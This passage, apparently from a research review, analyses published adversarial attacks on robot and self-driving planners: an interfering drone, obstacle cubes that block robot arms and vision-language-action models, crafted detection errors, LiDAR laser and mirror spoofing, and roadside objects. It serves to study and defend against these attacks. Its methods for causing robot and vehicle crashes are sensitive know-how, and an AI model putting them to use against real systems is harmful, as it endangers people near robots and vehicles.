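per step. At κ = 10 the factor is 0.82, and reducing the error to a thousandth takes 35 steps. At κ = 1,000 it takes about 3,450.

An invented example shows how an obstacle can raise κ. Suppose the planner can move one point, whose two neighbours are fixed. The smoothness cost is 4 times the squared distance from the midpoint between the neighbours. An obstacle stands m metres to one side of that midpoint. When the point is s metres from the obstacle, the collision cost is 4(1 − s)² if s is at most 1, and zero otherwise.

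The lowest-cost position is (1 + m)/2 metres from the obstacle. There, the curvature towards and away from the obstacle is 16. Parallel to the route it is only 16m/(1 + m), because a point that slides forwards or backwards also gets farther from the obstacle, and the lower collision cost offsets much of the added smoothness cost. Dividing the two gives

κ = 1 + 1/m

so κ is 3 if the obstacle is 50 centimetres from the midpoint, 11 at 10 centimetres and 101 at 1 centimetre. If the obstacle is exactly on the midpoint, all directions away from it are equally good and the slope can't guide the planner. Vemprala and Kapoor call such gradients ambiguous. In a simple two-dimensional test with one obstacle, they found positions where ambiguous gradients made the planner fail completely.

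### Why the tested planners are less sensitive to κ

Loco and Fast use more advanced methods than gradient descent. Newton's method uses the Hessian to rescale the problem, which turns the narrow valley into a round bowl, as lecture notes by Meila show. It reaches the minimum of an exact quadratic in one step, whatever the value of κ.

Finding the full Hessian takes a lot of computation, so quasi-Newton methods estimate it from the slopes they measure along the way. Loco uses one of these, BFGS. The tests of Fast used L-BFGS, which stores less information, and SLSQP, which can also handle constraints. *Non-asymptotic Global Convergence Analysis of BFGS with the Armijo-Wolfe Line Search* (Jin, Jiang and Mokhtari, 2024) proves a guarantee for BFGS that at first matches the one for gradient descent, so it is weak if κ is large. If the curvature changes smoothly enough, the guaranteed rate later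 stops depending on κ and eventually improves further. *Affine-Invariant Global Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of BFGS under Self-Concordance* (Jin and Mokhtari, 2025) adds that the initial guess for the Hessian affects how soon the faster rate applies.

The figure of 3,450 steps therefore doesn't predict how long Loco or Fast would take. The proofs limit how slow BFGS can be but don't show that a high κ slows it down, although Vemprala and Kapoor say it generally does. The proofs also assume a convex cost, which has no separate valleys, but obstacles usually create several. A planner that starts in the wrong valley can converge quickly to a bad trajectory. *Histo-Planner* (2025) gives the example of a trajectory that starts in an hourglass-shaped gap between obstacles, where the obstacles push on it and it gets stuck.

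### How the attacker chooses its position

Ideally, the attacker would move to the position with the highest κ, but it can't see the planner's cost function. Vemprala and Kapoor use the target's change of heading instead. If the target turns sharply when the attacker is at a given position, they assume κ is high there.

This assumption is only partly justified. In the example above, moving the obstacle from 10 centimetres to 1 centimetre from the midpoint raises κ from 11 to 101, but the planner's point shifts only from 45 to 49.5 centimetres off the midpoint. The attacker can therefore use the size of the swerve to decide which way to move the obstacle, but can learn little from it about how high κ is. A sharp turn may also be a well-conditioned response to a large obstacle.

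Vemprala and Kapoor first used Bayesian optimization to find the obstacle position that causes the largest turn. They recorded how the target reacted to an obstacle in random positions and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the turn for untested positions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then picks the position with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far. This needs far fewer trials than testing every position, but it was still too slow to run during a flight.

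The main experiments therefore used a cheaper rule:

attack angle = current heading + ½ × latest change in heading

If the target has just turned 20 degrees left to avoid a pillar, the attacker moves to a position 10 degrees to the left of the target's new heading, so the target has the pillar on one side and the attacker on the other. Vemprala and Kapoor found that the rule produced similar positions to Bayesian optimization and had a similar effect, but the success rates below come only from the rule.

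### Results on the crowded map

The target started at a random point on one edge of the map and flew towards the opposite side, replanning at every step. The attacker started at a random location and could fly no faster than the target. Each planner ran with its default weights and again with a heavier collision weight. The table gives the results of 100 trials per condition.

| Planner and solver | Collision weight | Success without attacker | Success with attacker | Hit the map | Hit the attacker |
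|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | default | 98% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Loco, BFGS | heavier | 99% | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | default | 84% | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | heavier | 100% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | default | 88% | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | heavier | 100% | 44% | 48% | 8% |

*The last two columns are for trials with the attacker.*

The heavier collision weight helped all three, though they still failed in 47 to 56 percent of trials. In the one-point example, replacing the collision weight of 4 with w gives κ = 1 + w/(4m), so a heavier weight makes the conditioning worse. The improvement is therefore hard to explain if a high κ caused most of the crashes. With their default weights, the planners may have kept too little clearance in order to make their paths smoother. *STITCHER* (2025) reports this weakness in planners that treat collisions as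 penalties, in tests without an attacker.

As a control, Vemprala and Kapoor had the second drone fly in a random straight line, and the target reached its goal in 90 percent of 100 trials. They don't state which planner or weights they used, but the gap between 90 percent and the 10 to 53 percent under attack is far too large to be due to chance.

But a drone on a random line soon flies away from the target, while the attacker keeps following it. The control therefore shows that being followed is much worse for the target than being passed, but it doesn't show that the heading rule chooses especially good positions. A better control would follow the target at the same distance and choose a side at random.

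Vemprala and Kapoor also tested an attacker that ignored the safety distance between the drones. It hit the target in 77 percent of trials, and the target hit something in the map in another 21 percent. This attack is more effective but destroys the attacker.

### Did the attack slow the planner down?

On a second map with few obstacles, the target rarely crashed, but the attack still raised the average number of iterations, or optimization steps, per plan, as it did on the crowded map. In one sample flight, Vemprala and Kapoor used the highest iteration count seen without an attacker as a limit. With the attacker present, Loco exceeded this limit in 40 percent of its replanning steps and Fast in 30 percent. Loco's condition number also rose very high at times.

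This is the best evidence that the attack makes the optimization itself harder. However, the 40 and 30 percent come from one flight per planner, and the paper doesn't report how closely the rises in κ matched the slow steps. It also doesn't convert iterations into seconds, and an extra hundred iterations don't matter if the computer finishes them before the next command is due.

To check whether the attacker was just crowding the target, Vemprala and Kapoor made it keep various minimum distances from the target. Over ten trials, the effect on iteration counts stayed about the same, which supports their view that closeness alone doesn't explain the slowdown. But the collision term depends on distance from the route, and an attacker far from the target may still be close to the route ahead of it. Vemprala and Kapoor also didn't report crashes for this test, so crowding could still explain many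 crashes.

All of this took place in simulation, where both drones knew the map and each other's exact state. The target flew at constant speed, and the simulation left out the drones' orientation and only approximated their flight dynamics. With physical drones, the attacker would have to estimate the target's change of heading from noisy measurements, and the target might notice the attacker too late to plan around it.

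### What later work adds

Recent research supports the concern about poor local minima. Much of it studies model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot optimizes a short stretch of trajectory, carries out the first part, then optimizes again. According to *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026), standard MPC can get stuck when several obstacles restrict the same passage, because the optimizer usually keeps the trajectory on the side of each obstacle where it started.

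*Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to optimize several routes around the obstacles in parallel and choose among the results. Trying both sides of every obstacle soon becomes impractical, since 5 obstacles give 32 combinations and 10 give 1,024. An attacker can double the work of a planner that tries every combination by adding one obstacle to its list.

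Some layouts are slow to solve even without an attacker. *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors with Feasibility-Perturbed Trust-Region SQP for Certified Nonholonomic Motion Planning* (2026) tested an optimization planner called OBCA-CT on 820 problems. The planner solved 791 within a minute. The other 29 were run again with a one-hour limit, and these runs took a median of 195 seconds and a maximum of 3,913. An attacker could search for layouts like these to waste a planner's time.

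The damage depends on what the robot does when the solver is late. *Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a controller for Nav2 that typically takes 13 to 19 milliseconds of the 50 allowed. If the solver takes longer, the controller waits for it to finish, which is Nav2's default behaviour. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a controller that instead stops the solver at a time limit and uses the unfinished plan. At a limit of 30 milliseconds, 55 percent of the optimizations ran out of time, but the paper reports that performance declined gradually across 40 simulated driving scenarios, so needing more iterations doesn't necessarily lead to a crash.

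Some solvers have a guaranteed maximum number of iterations. Wu, Che and colleagues (2025) prove such a limit in *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*. It depends on the number of variables but not on the data, so moving an obstacle could not raise it. Their proof covers only convex quadratic problems in which each variable has a fixed range, and obstacle avoidance is generally not such a problem. Capping the iterations of an ordinary solver is not equivalent, because the solver may stop without a usable answer. *EIQP* (2025) requires that, before the deadline, a certified solver either return a solution or detect that none exists.

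None of this work repeats the 2020 attack. Research on adversarial delays has concentrated on perception. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) attacked a system that lets vehicles combine their sensor data. On a real-world vehicle testbed, manipulated messages increased the system's processing time more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame. This shows that an attacker can cause dangerous delays outside simulation, but not that a moving obstacle can cause them in a path planner.

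Sah, Banday and Keshavan (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles*, study an obstacle that tries to cause a collision. Many controllers check a mathematical safety condition before each command, using the obstacle's current velocity. If the obstacle then turns or accelerates, the robot may no longer be safe even though the condition still holds. Their version of the condition accounts for the sharpest turn and strongest acceleration the obstacle could make, and it substantially reduced collisions in simulation. In a crowded space, this stricter condition can rule out every command, so they also offer softer versions that penalize violations instead of forbidding them.

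## How many obstacles does it take to stop a robot arm?

In simulations by Tang and colleagues, five cubes with 5-centimetre edges were enough to keep a robot arm from finding a route over a cluttered table within five seconds. When they placed the cubes at random, they needed between 39 and 93. Their attacker never runs the planner, whereas an earlier attack repeatedly tested placements on it.

### Blocking the arm or hiding an obstacle from it

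*Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024), from a research group at King's College London, describes the earlier attack and one other. In a planner-failure attack, the attacker changes the scene so that the planner finds no solution. A blind-spot attack relies on an object that the sensors miss because another object hides it or it is outside the camera's view.

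Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above a table looks down at a box 30 centimetres tall, whose far edge is 1 metre away horizontally. The box hides the next 25 centimetres of the table, enough to hide a 10-centimetre cube right behind it. If the planner treats unseen space as free, it may send the arm through the cube. If it treats unseen space as occupied, the arm won't hit the cube, but the box now blocks far more than its own volume, which makes a planner-failure attack easier.

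In problems generated with an existing benchmark tool, the first attack made the planner fail 95 percent of the time, and the second, the blind-spot attack, made it return a route that led to a collision 90 percent of the time. The blind-spot attack is more dangerous despite its slightly lower rate, because a robot usually stands still when planning fails. Wu and colleagues present these as the first physical attacks on motion planners, although Vemprala and Kapoor had simulated an interfering drone four years earlier.

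Tang and colleagues reran the planner-failure attack for comparison. It was much weaker in their tests, where five cubes made planning fail in only 47 percent of runs on average. The two sets of tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but a likely one is the difference in how they define the goal. In the original attack, the gripper must reach one exact pose (position and orientation), while Tang and colleagues accept any pose in a region around the object.

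A goal region is harder to block than a single final position. A gripper can often pick up a cup just as well from a centimetre further left, and a seven-joint arm can usually reach the same pose with its elbow in different places, just as a person can move an elbow while keeping a hand on a table. The attacker therefore has to block many final positions and the routes to all of them.

### A map of the space the arm tends to fill

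Tang and colleagues start by sampling 15,000 positions in which the arm touches neither itself nor anything in the scene. They divide the space around the arm into voxels, small cubes 2 centimetres across. For each sampled position, they add a weight to every voxel the arm fills. The totals form a heat map, with the highest values where many heavily weighted positions overlap.

The weight of a position is

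w = m / (m + 0.01) × min(d / 0.1, 1)

where d is the distance in metres from the arm to the nearest object and m is the manipulability, a measure of how freely the gripper can move in every direction. It is calculated as √det(JJᵀ), where J is the matrix that converts joint speeds into gripper speed. A fully stretched arm can't move its gripper any further outward, so m drops to zero. A position with m = 0.05 and 5 centimetres of clearance has a weight of 0.83 × 0.5, or about 0.42.

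The weights are meant to favour positions that planners favour. It is doubtful that they do so for a planner like RRT, which samples positions at random and only checks them for collisions. Its routes may still run mostly through open space because more of its samples fall there. Tang and colleagues report no test of an unweighted map, so it is unclear how much the weights help.

Once the attacker knows the task, the program looks only within 30 centimetres of the line from the start to the goal. Without this restriction, the hottest voxels would be those of the arm's fixed base, which fills the same space in all 15,000 positions. The program puts the first cube where it covers the most heat, then each later cube where it covers the most remaining heat. The centres of the cubes must be at least 5 centimetres apart.

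Say position A would cover 100 units of heat, position B 90 and position C 40. If A also covers 80 of B's units, B adds only 10 once A is in place. The program chooses A and then C, which spreads the cubes out.

### Results for three planners

The simulated arm was a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda. Tang and colleagues tested it with RRT, PRM* and BKPIECE, a planner that grows search trees from both the start and the goal and steers them towards less explored regions. They built five tabletop scenes and report detailed figures for three. The table shows the planning success rate over 500 runs per setting.

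| Scene | Planner | 5 random cubes | 5 cubes, querying the planner | 1 cube, heat map | 3 cubes, heat map | 5 cubes, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RRT | 85.1% | 53.0% | 79.6% | 31.8% | 0% |
| 1 | PRM* | 82.2% | 75.2% | 80.6% | 38.6% | 0% |
| 1 | BKPIECE | 79.4% | 52.8% | 66.4% | 22.4% | 0% |
| 2 | RRT | 84.4% | 48.6% | 70.6% | 59.2% | 0% |
| 2 | PRM* | 74.6% | 49.0% | 74.6% | 60.8% | 0% |
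| 2 | BKPIECE | 73.2% | 39.8% | 61.8% | 37.0% | 0% |
| 3 | RRT | 94.4% | 54.2% | 83.2% | 65.0% | 0% |
| 3 | PRM* | 99.0% | 59.6% | 71.2% | 47.4% | 0% |
| 3 | BKPIECE | 93.4% | 41.6% | 80.6% | 55.2% | 0% |

*The querying attack is the original version by Wu and colleagues.*

Random cubes had almost no effect on the planners' average success rate, which was 86 percent with one cube and 85 percent with five. Most of the failures in those runs therefore probably had other causes, but the experiment included no runs without added cubes, which would have settled this. If the planners would have succeeded about 86 percent of the time without added cubes, a single cube placed by heat map had a modest effect, lowering the rate to 74 percent.

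With 500 runs per setting, differences of less than about 5 percentage points could be due to chance. A single cube placed by heat map was therefore no better than a random one against PRM* in Scene 1, where the success rates were 80.6 and 81.0 percent. Three cubes make the advantage clear, with an average success rate of 46 percent against 85 percent for three random ones. (One oddity is that 500 runs can only give multiples of 0.2 percent, which rules out the 85.1 percent in the first row. Such slips are too small to affect the comparison.)

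Tang and colleagues also measured how many cubes each method needed to reduce the success rate to zero. For RRT in Scene 1, the heat map needed 4.1 cubes, the planner-querying attack 12.4 and random placement 50.8. For PRM* in Scene 3, the figures were 4.4, 10.9 and 93.2. The fractional counts are presumably averages over repeated tests. Two of the figures for BKPIECE in Scene 3 can't both be right, since it reportedly took 4.3 cubes to reduce the success rate to 20 percent but only 4.2 to reduce it to zero.

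Five of these cubes have a combined volume of about 0.6 litres. They can block so much because the arm is thick. If a link is 12 centimetres thick, its centre line has to stay at least 6 centimetres away from every cube, so each cube blocks a strip 17 centimetres wide. The link also can't fit through a 10-centimetre gap between two cubes. Inflating obstacles on a cost map has the same effect. The number of obstacles needed also depends on their size, and one large board might block as much as all five cubes.

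Even when the planner succeeded, the arm often had less room. With BKPIECE in Scene 3, the estimated clearance, measured in joint angles, was less than half as large with one cube placed by heat map as with one placed at random. Three cubes roughly halved it again. These averages include only successful runs, so they don't show how tight the routes were in failed runs.

### Why did the attacker with more access do worse?

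The planner-querying attack can test its cubes on RRT, yet it needed about three times as many as the heat-map method to stop RRT in Scene 1. Tang and colleagues suggest that the planner-querying attack fits its obstacles too closely to the planner's sampling patterns and misses other routes.

A shortage of trials could also explain the result. Placing five cubes means choosing 15 coordinates, and RRT is random, so a placement that blocks it once may not block it the next time. The attack took about 1,225 seconds per task. If each failed planning attempt uses the full five seconds, that is enough time for only 245 failures.

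Tang and colleagues also wrote a version of the attack that aims at the whole goal region and can query PRM* or BKPIECE directly. With five cubes, it lowered the two planners' average success rate by only about 2 percentage points more than the original did, so aiming at the wrong kind of goal was not the original's main weakness. A longer search, or one that starts from the heat map's placement, might beat the heat map alone. The heat-map method doesn't necessarily find the best placement, so the four or five cubes in these tests are an upper limit on the number an attacker would need in these scenes.

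### Did the cubes close every route?

Tang and colleagues define a successful attack as one that leaves no valid path, but they measure whether the planner finds a path in one five-second attempt. A failure may therefore mean only that a valid path remained but was too hard to find in time.

Zero successes in 500 runs makes it unlikely that the true success rate is above 0.6 percent. If the rate were 0.5 percent, a robot that kept trying for 83 minutes would make 1,000 attempts and have a 99 percent chance of finding a route. In a warehouse this might not matter, since an arm that needs an hour to plan one movement has effectively stopped. But a faster computer or a planner that is better at narrow passages could defeat the attack only if a route remains.

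Success ranged from 22 to 65 percent across the nine combinations with three cubes, and fell to zero in all of them with five. This sudden drop is some evidence that the cubes closed the routes. However, all three planners have trouble with narrow passages, so they could all have missed a small remaining gap. Running the planners for much longer on the same scenes would be a simple way to look for surviving routes.

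The published planning times don't help much. Tang and colleagues say they counted each failure as five seconds. BKPIECE failed in 23 percent of runs with one random cube in Scene 1, so its average should be at least 1.15 seconds, but the paper gives 0.5. Either some failures ended early or the average leaves failures out. When every run failed, the averages were close to five seconds, so in those cases the planners seem to have run out of time.

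### What the mathematical guarantee covers

According to Tang and colleagues, the 63 percent guarantee for greedy searches (exactly 1 − 1/e) applies to their method because adding cubes brings diminishing returns in the heat covered. The guarantee is only about that coverage, so the planner may fail in fewer than 63 percent of runs, or in none.

The most important voxels may not be the hottest. Suppose an arm has to reach through a small opening into a cabinet. Only a few of the 15,000 random positions will have the arm through the opening, and the formula gives these low weights because the arm is close to the frame. The voxels in the opening therefore stay cool, while those in the open space in front of the cabinet become hot. A cube in the opening could stop the arm completely, but the program would put it in the open space, where the arm can move around it. Tang and colleagues call the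 hot regions "spatial bottlenecks", but the heat map doesn't show whether every route has to pass through them, as it would through a bottleneck.

The standard proof of the 63 percent figure also assumes that the only limit is the number of cubes. Here the cubes must be a minimum distance apart too, so an early choice can rule out a better one later. Neither problem prevented the attack from working on the three tabletop scenes. Scenes with cabinets, deep shelves or boxes to reach into would be a harder test.

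### Is the heat map reusable?

Building the heat map took 1,251 seconds, or about 21 minutes. After that, placing the cubes took 1.27 seconds per task. The planner-querying attack needs no preparation, but it took 1,225 seconds per task, and the version adapted to goal regions took 3,978 seconds with PRM*.

The heat-map attack is slightly slower than the original planner-querying attack for a single task, but for ten tasks it takes about 21 minutes in total, compared with 3.4 hours for the original. Tang and colleagues say an attacker needs to build the map only once for each type of robot, because it depends on the arm rather than on the layout of the scene.

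This contradicts their description of how they build the map. The program discards sampled positions that collide with objects in the scene, reduces the weights of positions close to those objects, and leaves occupied voxels out of the map. A map made for one table would therefore omit positions that are possible on another, and might include some that aren't. If the attacker has to rebuild the map for each new scene, the method saves time only when the arm has several tasks in the same scene.

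An attacker could avoid this by storing positions sampled without any objects, then checking them against each new scene and adding up the heat again. The speed would depend on how much of the 21 minutes those steps take, which the paper doesn't report. An old map might also work fairly well on a similar table. Building the map in one scene and running the attack in another would show how much less effective the attack becomes.

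### Do the same cubes stop learned systems?

Tang and colleagues also tested OpenVLA and π0.5, two vision-language-action models. These neural networks turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements without a separate path planner. The attacker knew nothing about either network. The table gives the success rates with one, three and five cubes.

| Placement | OpenVLA, 1 | OpenVLA, 3 | OpenVLA, 5 | π0.5, 1 | π0.5, 3 | π0.5, 5 |
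|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.6% | 43.6% | 43.2% | 58.6% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Querying RRT | 36.4% | 18.8% | 0% | 51.2% | 42.6% | 0% |
| Heat map | 34.0% | 0% | 0% | 47.4% | 14.2% | 0% |

The heat map has a clear advantage only with three cubes. With one cube, its differences from the planner-querying attack could be chance if each setting again had 500 runs. With five cubes, both attacks stop both models completely. Neither model was run without added cubes, so the table doesn't show how many failures with random cubes came from the cubes and how many from tasks the models couldn't do anyway.

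The middle row gives some reason to doubt Tang and colleagues' conclusion that classical planners and learned models share the same physical bottlenecks. When the planner-querying attack placed five cubes, RRT still found a route in about half of its runs. If the learned models faced the same layouts, they failed even though a route existed. They may be poor at steering around objects near their usual path. The unfamiliar look of a cube on the table is a less likely explanation, since randomly placed cubes look just as unfamiliar and did far less damage.

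The learned models also fail more dangerously than a classical planner, which usually reports within its time limit that it has found no route, so the arm doesn't move. Under attack, the learned models slowed down near a cube, drifted into it, and then swung back and forth or got stuck. Other attacks on learned systems change the camera image or the instruction, but this one only requires objects on the table.

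### The test on a physical arm

For the physical test, Tang and colleagues used a different arm, a Rokae xMatePro7. A depth camera scanned the workspace, and software turned the scan into a model of the surfaces the arm had to avoid. The attack program chose positions in this model, and the team fixed boxes at those positions.

With one box, the planner could still find a route, but it was narrow and awkward. Tang and colleagues report that with three or five boxes, the planner "consistently fails" to find a route in time and the arm safely stops. They give no success rates or number of trials, and they describe no physical runs with randomly placed boxes.

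The paper also says that this behaviour "perfectly matches" the simulation, which is true for five boxes but not for three. With three cubes in simulation, the planner succeeded at least 22 percent of the time in every combination and 46 percent of the time on average. If the physical arm failed every time with three boxes, either its scene was harder than the simulated ones or the team made only a few attempts. At a success rate of 46 percent, three attempts would all fail about one time in six.

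## How are driving planners misled by false detections and roadside objects?

A self-driving car's planner usually works from a list of detected objects, such as cars and pedestrians, each with a position and a direction. An attacker can corrupt this list so that the car brakes for a vehicle that isn't there or drives into a real one. An attacker can also leave the list accurate and place real objects that make the planner overreact. For example, a cardboard box beside the road can make the car stop in an empty lane. Better sensors would help against false detections, but they wouldn't stop the planner from overreacting to a box that the car already detects correctly.

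### Small perception errors that cause a crash

Engineers often test a detector separately from the planner by scoring how closely its output matches the real scene. Sadeghi and colleagues searched for errors that hardly lower this score but make the planner crash the car. They edited the list of detected objects directly and did not study how an attacker could cause the errors.

At each moment of a simulated drive, their program could shift a vehicle's position, turn it slightly or delete it from the list. The search had three steps:

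1. Run the scenario once for each vehicle, with that vehicle missing throughout. Keep the vehicles whose absence causes a collision.
2. Shorten the time for which the vehicle is missing, by repeated halving, as long as the car still crashes.
3. Restore some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and direction. Keep the change if the score rises and the car still crashes, then repeat.

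This is a black-box attack, since the program only needs to observe how the car drives. Sadeghi and colleagues adapted it from an attack on image classifiers that starts with a heavily altered image and makes it as similar to the original as possible while the classifier still misclassifies it.

They tested two planners in CARLA, a driving simulator. An optimization-based planner had to overtake a stationary car despite oncoming traffic, turn left across traffic and turn right. A simpler planner, which keeps to a path and adjusts its speed to the car in front, had to follow one car at constant speed and another that overtook a stationary vehicle. They first tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors for each scenario.

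The search still found a crash in all five scenarios. The table gives the results for the version of the score that penalizes long gaps in detection.

| Scenario | Missed detections after step 2 | Missed detections after step 3 | Mean position error after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 55 cm |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 5 cm |
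| Overtaking | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 21 cm |
| Right turn | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 14 cm |
| Left turn | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 12 cm |

In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors averaging 12 centimetres were enough to cause a collision. The percentages of missed detections in the paper's text are about ten times too low for these counts. The score averages errors over the whole drive, but a collision can depend on a second or two. The search concentrated its errors in the moments when the two vehicles were close. It also shifted a vehicle's detected position step by step, which misled the tracker, the program that links each detection to earlier ones.

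Most of these attacks scored above the 99th percentile of a leading detector's scores on recordings of real traffic. The comparison somewhat favors the attacks, because the simulated scenes contained only a few cars and were probably easier to score well on. The other cars also followed fixed paths, so they never braked to avoid the collision, but Sadeghi and colleagues saw very little difference when they ran the full simulation.

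### What it means that the failures are isolated

Sadeghi and colleagues then added random changes to each successful attack. As the changes grew, the share of drives that ended in a crash fell quickly, while the perception score stayed high for longer. The attacks are therefore relatively isolated in the planner's input space (all the sequences of detections it could receive), and many sequences very similar to a successful attack are harmless.

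This makes any one of these failures unlikely to happen by accident. Suppose a crash requires the detector to miss a car at one particular moment, which has a 1 in 100 chance. If it also requires four position errors, each with a 1 in 10 chance of falling in the right range, the chance drops to 1 in a million. The attacks were fairly likely under a statistical model of the detector's errors, but that likelihood is for one exact sequence of errors. The chance of a crash also depends on how many similar sequences are fatal.

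There may still be many isolated failures, and together they could matter. Sadeghi and colleagues could not estimate the total number. None of the 100 random samples produced a collision, but a planner that crashed in 3 percent of drives would still pass such a test about 5 percent of the time. Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures, which is the main argument for a directed search.

Isolation also makes an attack harder, because the attacker would have to produce almost exactly the right errors at the right moments. An attacker who can hide a car completely for several seconds needs much less precision.

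### Adding and hiding obstacles with a laser

An attacker can interfere with a LiDAR's timing by sending it extra light pulses. If a pulse reaches the sensor 100 nanoseconds before the true reflection, the sensor may place the surface 15 metres too close. Many such pulses can create a false obstacle. An attacker can also hide a real obstacle by sending so many pulses that the sensor fails to record the true reflections from the obstacle's direction.

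The first attempts against driving software had little success. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), simply replaying false pulses never produced an obstacle in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, because a real car reflects far more points over a much wider angle. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a false vehicle placed just ahead of a fast car made the car brake hard in Apollo's simulator. Attack equipment has since improved. *ATLAS* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses between 100 and 1,000 false points per attack and cites a device that can inject up to 4,200.

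*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest published test on a moving vehicle. Earlier experimenters had attacked vehicles at 5 km/h or less, from at most 15 metres away. Sato and colleagues built a device that tracks the sensor automatically, and aimed it at a vehicle approaching at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. It hid an object with a success rate of at least 96 percent until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which they give as the braking distance. To stop within 20 metres from that speed, a car would have to brake immediately and almost as hard as it can on a dry road. The device could also add more than 1,000 false points at 60 km/h.

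Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect a dummy car and drove into it. But this test was run at 5 km/h on a closed private road, so the two results together don't show a software-controlled vehicle crashing at 60 km/h.

Some newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a pattern so that they can recognize their own reflections. Varying the timing prevents an attacker from placing false points precisely, but hiding objects doesn't require that precision. Sato and colleagues developed a version of the hiding attack that removed at least 96 percent of the points in a limited sector, even when the sensor checked for the pattern.

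Their tests assume a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes laser attacks as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because the attacker has to aim precisely and keep the beam on the sensor. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, hiding an object leads to a collision only if the attack is nearly continuous, the object is close and the software gives LiDAR data more weight than data from the other sensors. If a camera still detects the object and the software relies on the camera, the planner receives a correct list of objects.

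### Mirrors

An attacker can also deceive a LiDAR with ordinary flat mirrors instead of a laser, as Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Seeing is Deceiving*. Suppose a mirror 8 metres from the sensor deflects a beam onto a wall 4 metres from the mirror. The light returns the same way, so the sensor measures a distance of 12 metres. It calculates positions as if light travelled in a straight line, so it places a false surface 4 metres behind the mirror. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the beams that would have hit it.

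Yahia and colleagues tested this mirror attack on a vehicle running Autoware. The false points entered its map of occupied space and led to unnecessary emergency braking. Unlike most laser attacks, a mirror doesn't have to be aimed while the vehicle moves. Because it reflects the sensor's own pulses, checking for their pattern would probably not filter out the false points. However, the false object appears only where the mirror, the reflected surface and the vehicle line up, and someone has to leave a mirror by the road.

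### Errors in the vehicle's own position

False laser points can also mislead the localization program. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), added points displaced a ground robot's estimated position by 2.8 to 4.8 metres, depending on the localization method. Adding points was more effective than removing them in simulation but less effective on the physical robot. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.2 percent for false points whose distance keeps changing, compared with 22.8 percent for a false wall that stays in place. The moving points probably work better because localization programs compare successive scans and can mistake the points' movement for the vehicle's own.

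Much smaller errors can disrupt a planner. Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, tested OpenPlanner 2.5, the local planner of a driverless shuttle that runs on European roads. The planner generates several paths parallel to the planned route and chooses the one with the lowest cost, which is a weighted sum of five terms, including distance from the central path, collision risk and a penalty for switching paths.

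In a simple simulation, the shuttle had to overtake a vehicle moving at 3 metres per second. The attacker, who already had access to the shuttle's internal network, either falsified its position during the manoeuvre or delayed the position messages. Roberts and colleagues ran 300 normal trials and 100 for each attack.

| Attack | Successful overtaking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 4.6% |
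| Sideways error, smallest | 24% | 24% |
| Sideways error, medium | 2% | 5% |
| Sideways error, about 1 metre | 0% | 13% |
| Lengthwise error, smallest | 24% | 23% |
| Lengthwise error, medium | 5% | 58% |
| Lengthwise error, about 1 metre | 0% | 34% |
| Delay of 0.3 seconds | 51% | 20% |
| Delay of 0.6 seconds | 47% | 21% |
| Delay of 1 second | 29% | 41% |

According to the paper, the smallest sideways error was 20 to 25 centimetres, and it halved the success rate. Larger errors caused fewer collisions because the shuttle usually braked in the passing lane instead. An attacker who wants a crash may therefore do better with a small error, which is also harder to tell from ordinary noise.

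Roberts and colleagues conclude that delays of up to about 0.6 seconds have little effect, yet the table shows collisions rising from 4.6 percent in normal trials to 20 percent. The 4.6 percent figure may be wrong, because the outcomes of the normal trials add up to only 90 percent, while those of every attack add up to 100. If the missing 10 percent were collisions, the normal rate was 14.6 percent and the short delays made little difference.

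The planner also failed in almost half of the normal trials. Roberts and colleagues explain that it was still in development, so the results are weak evidence of how a mature planner would perform. The study tested only one manoeuvre, in which a small sideways error matters a great deal.

### Harmless objects that stop a car

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied planners that receive a correct description of the scene. They looked for objects that shouldn't affect the car but make it stop or abandon a manoeuvre. Their threat model allows only ordinary objects and road users, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other cars. The attacker can't block the road, because stopping would then be the right decision.

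A flaw in Apollo's planner can make it overreact to objects beside an empty lane. The planner keeps 40 centimetres from any stationary object. If boxes stand just outside both edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, it subtracts 40 centimetres from each side, leaving 1.9 metres. The car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats the lane as blocked, although the car would fit with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. Inflating obstacles by a safety margin can likewise make a small robot's planner treat a passable doorway as blocked.

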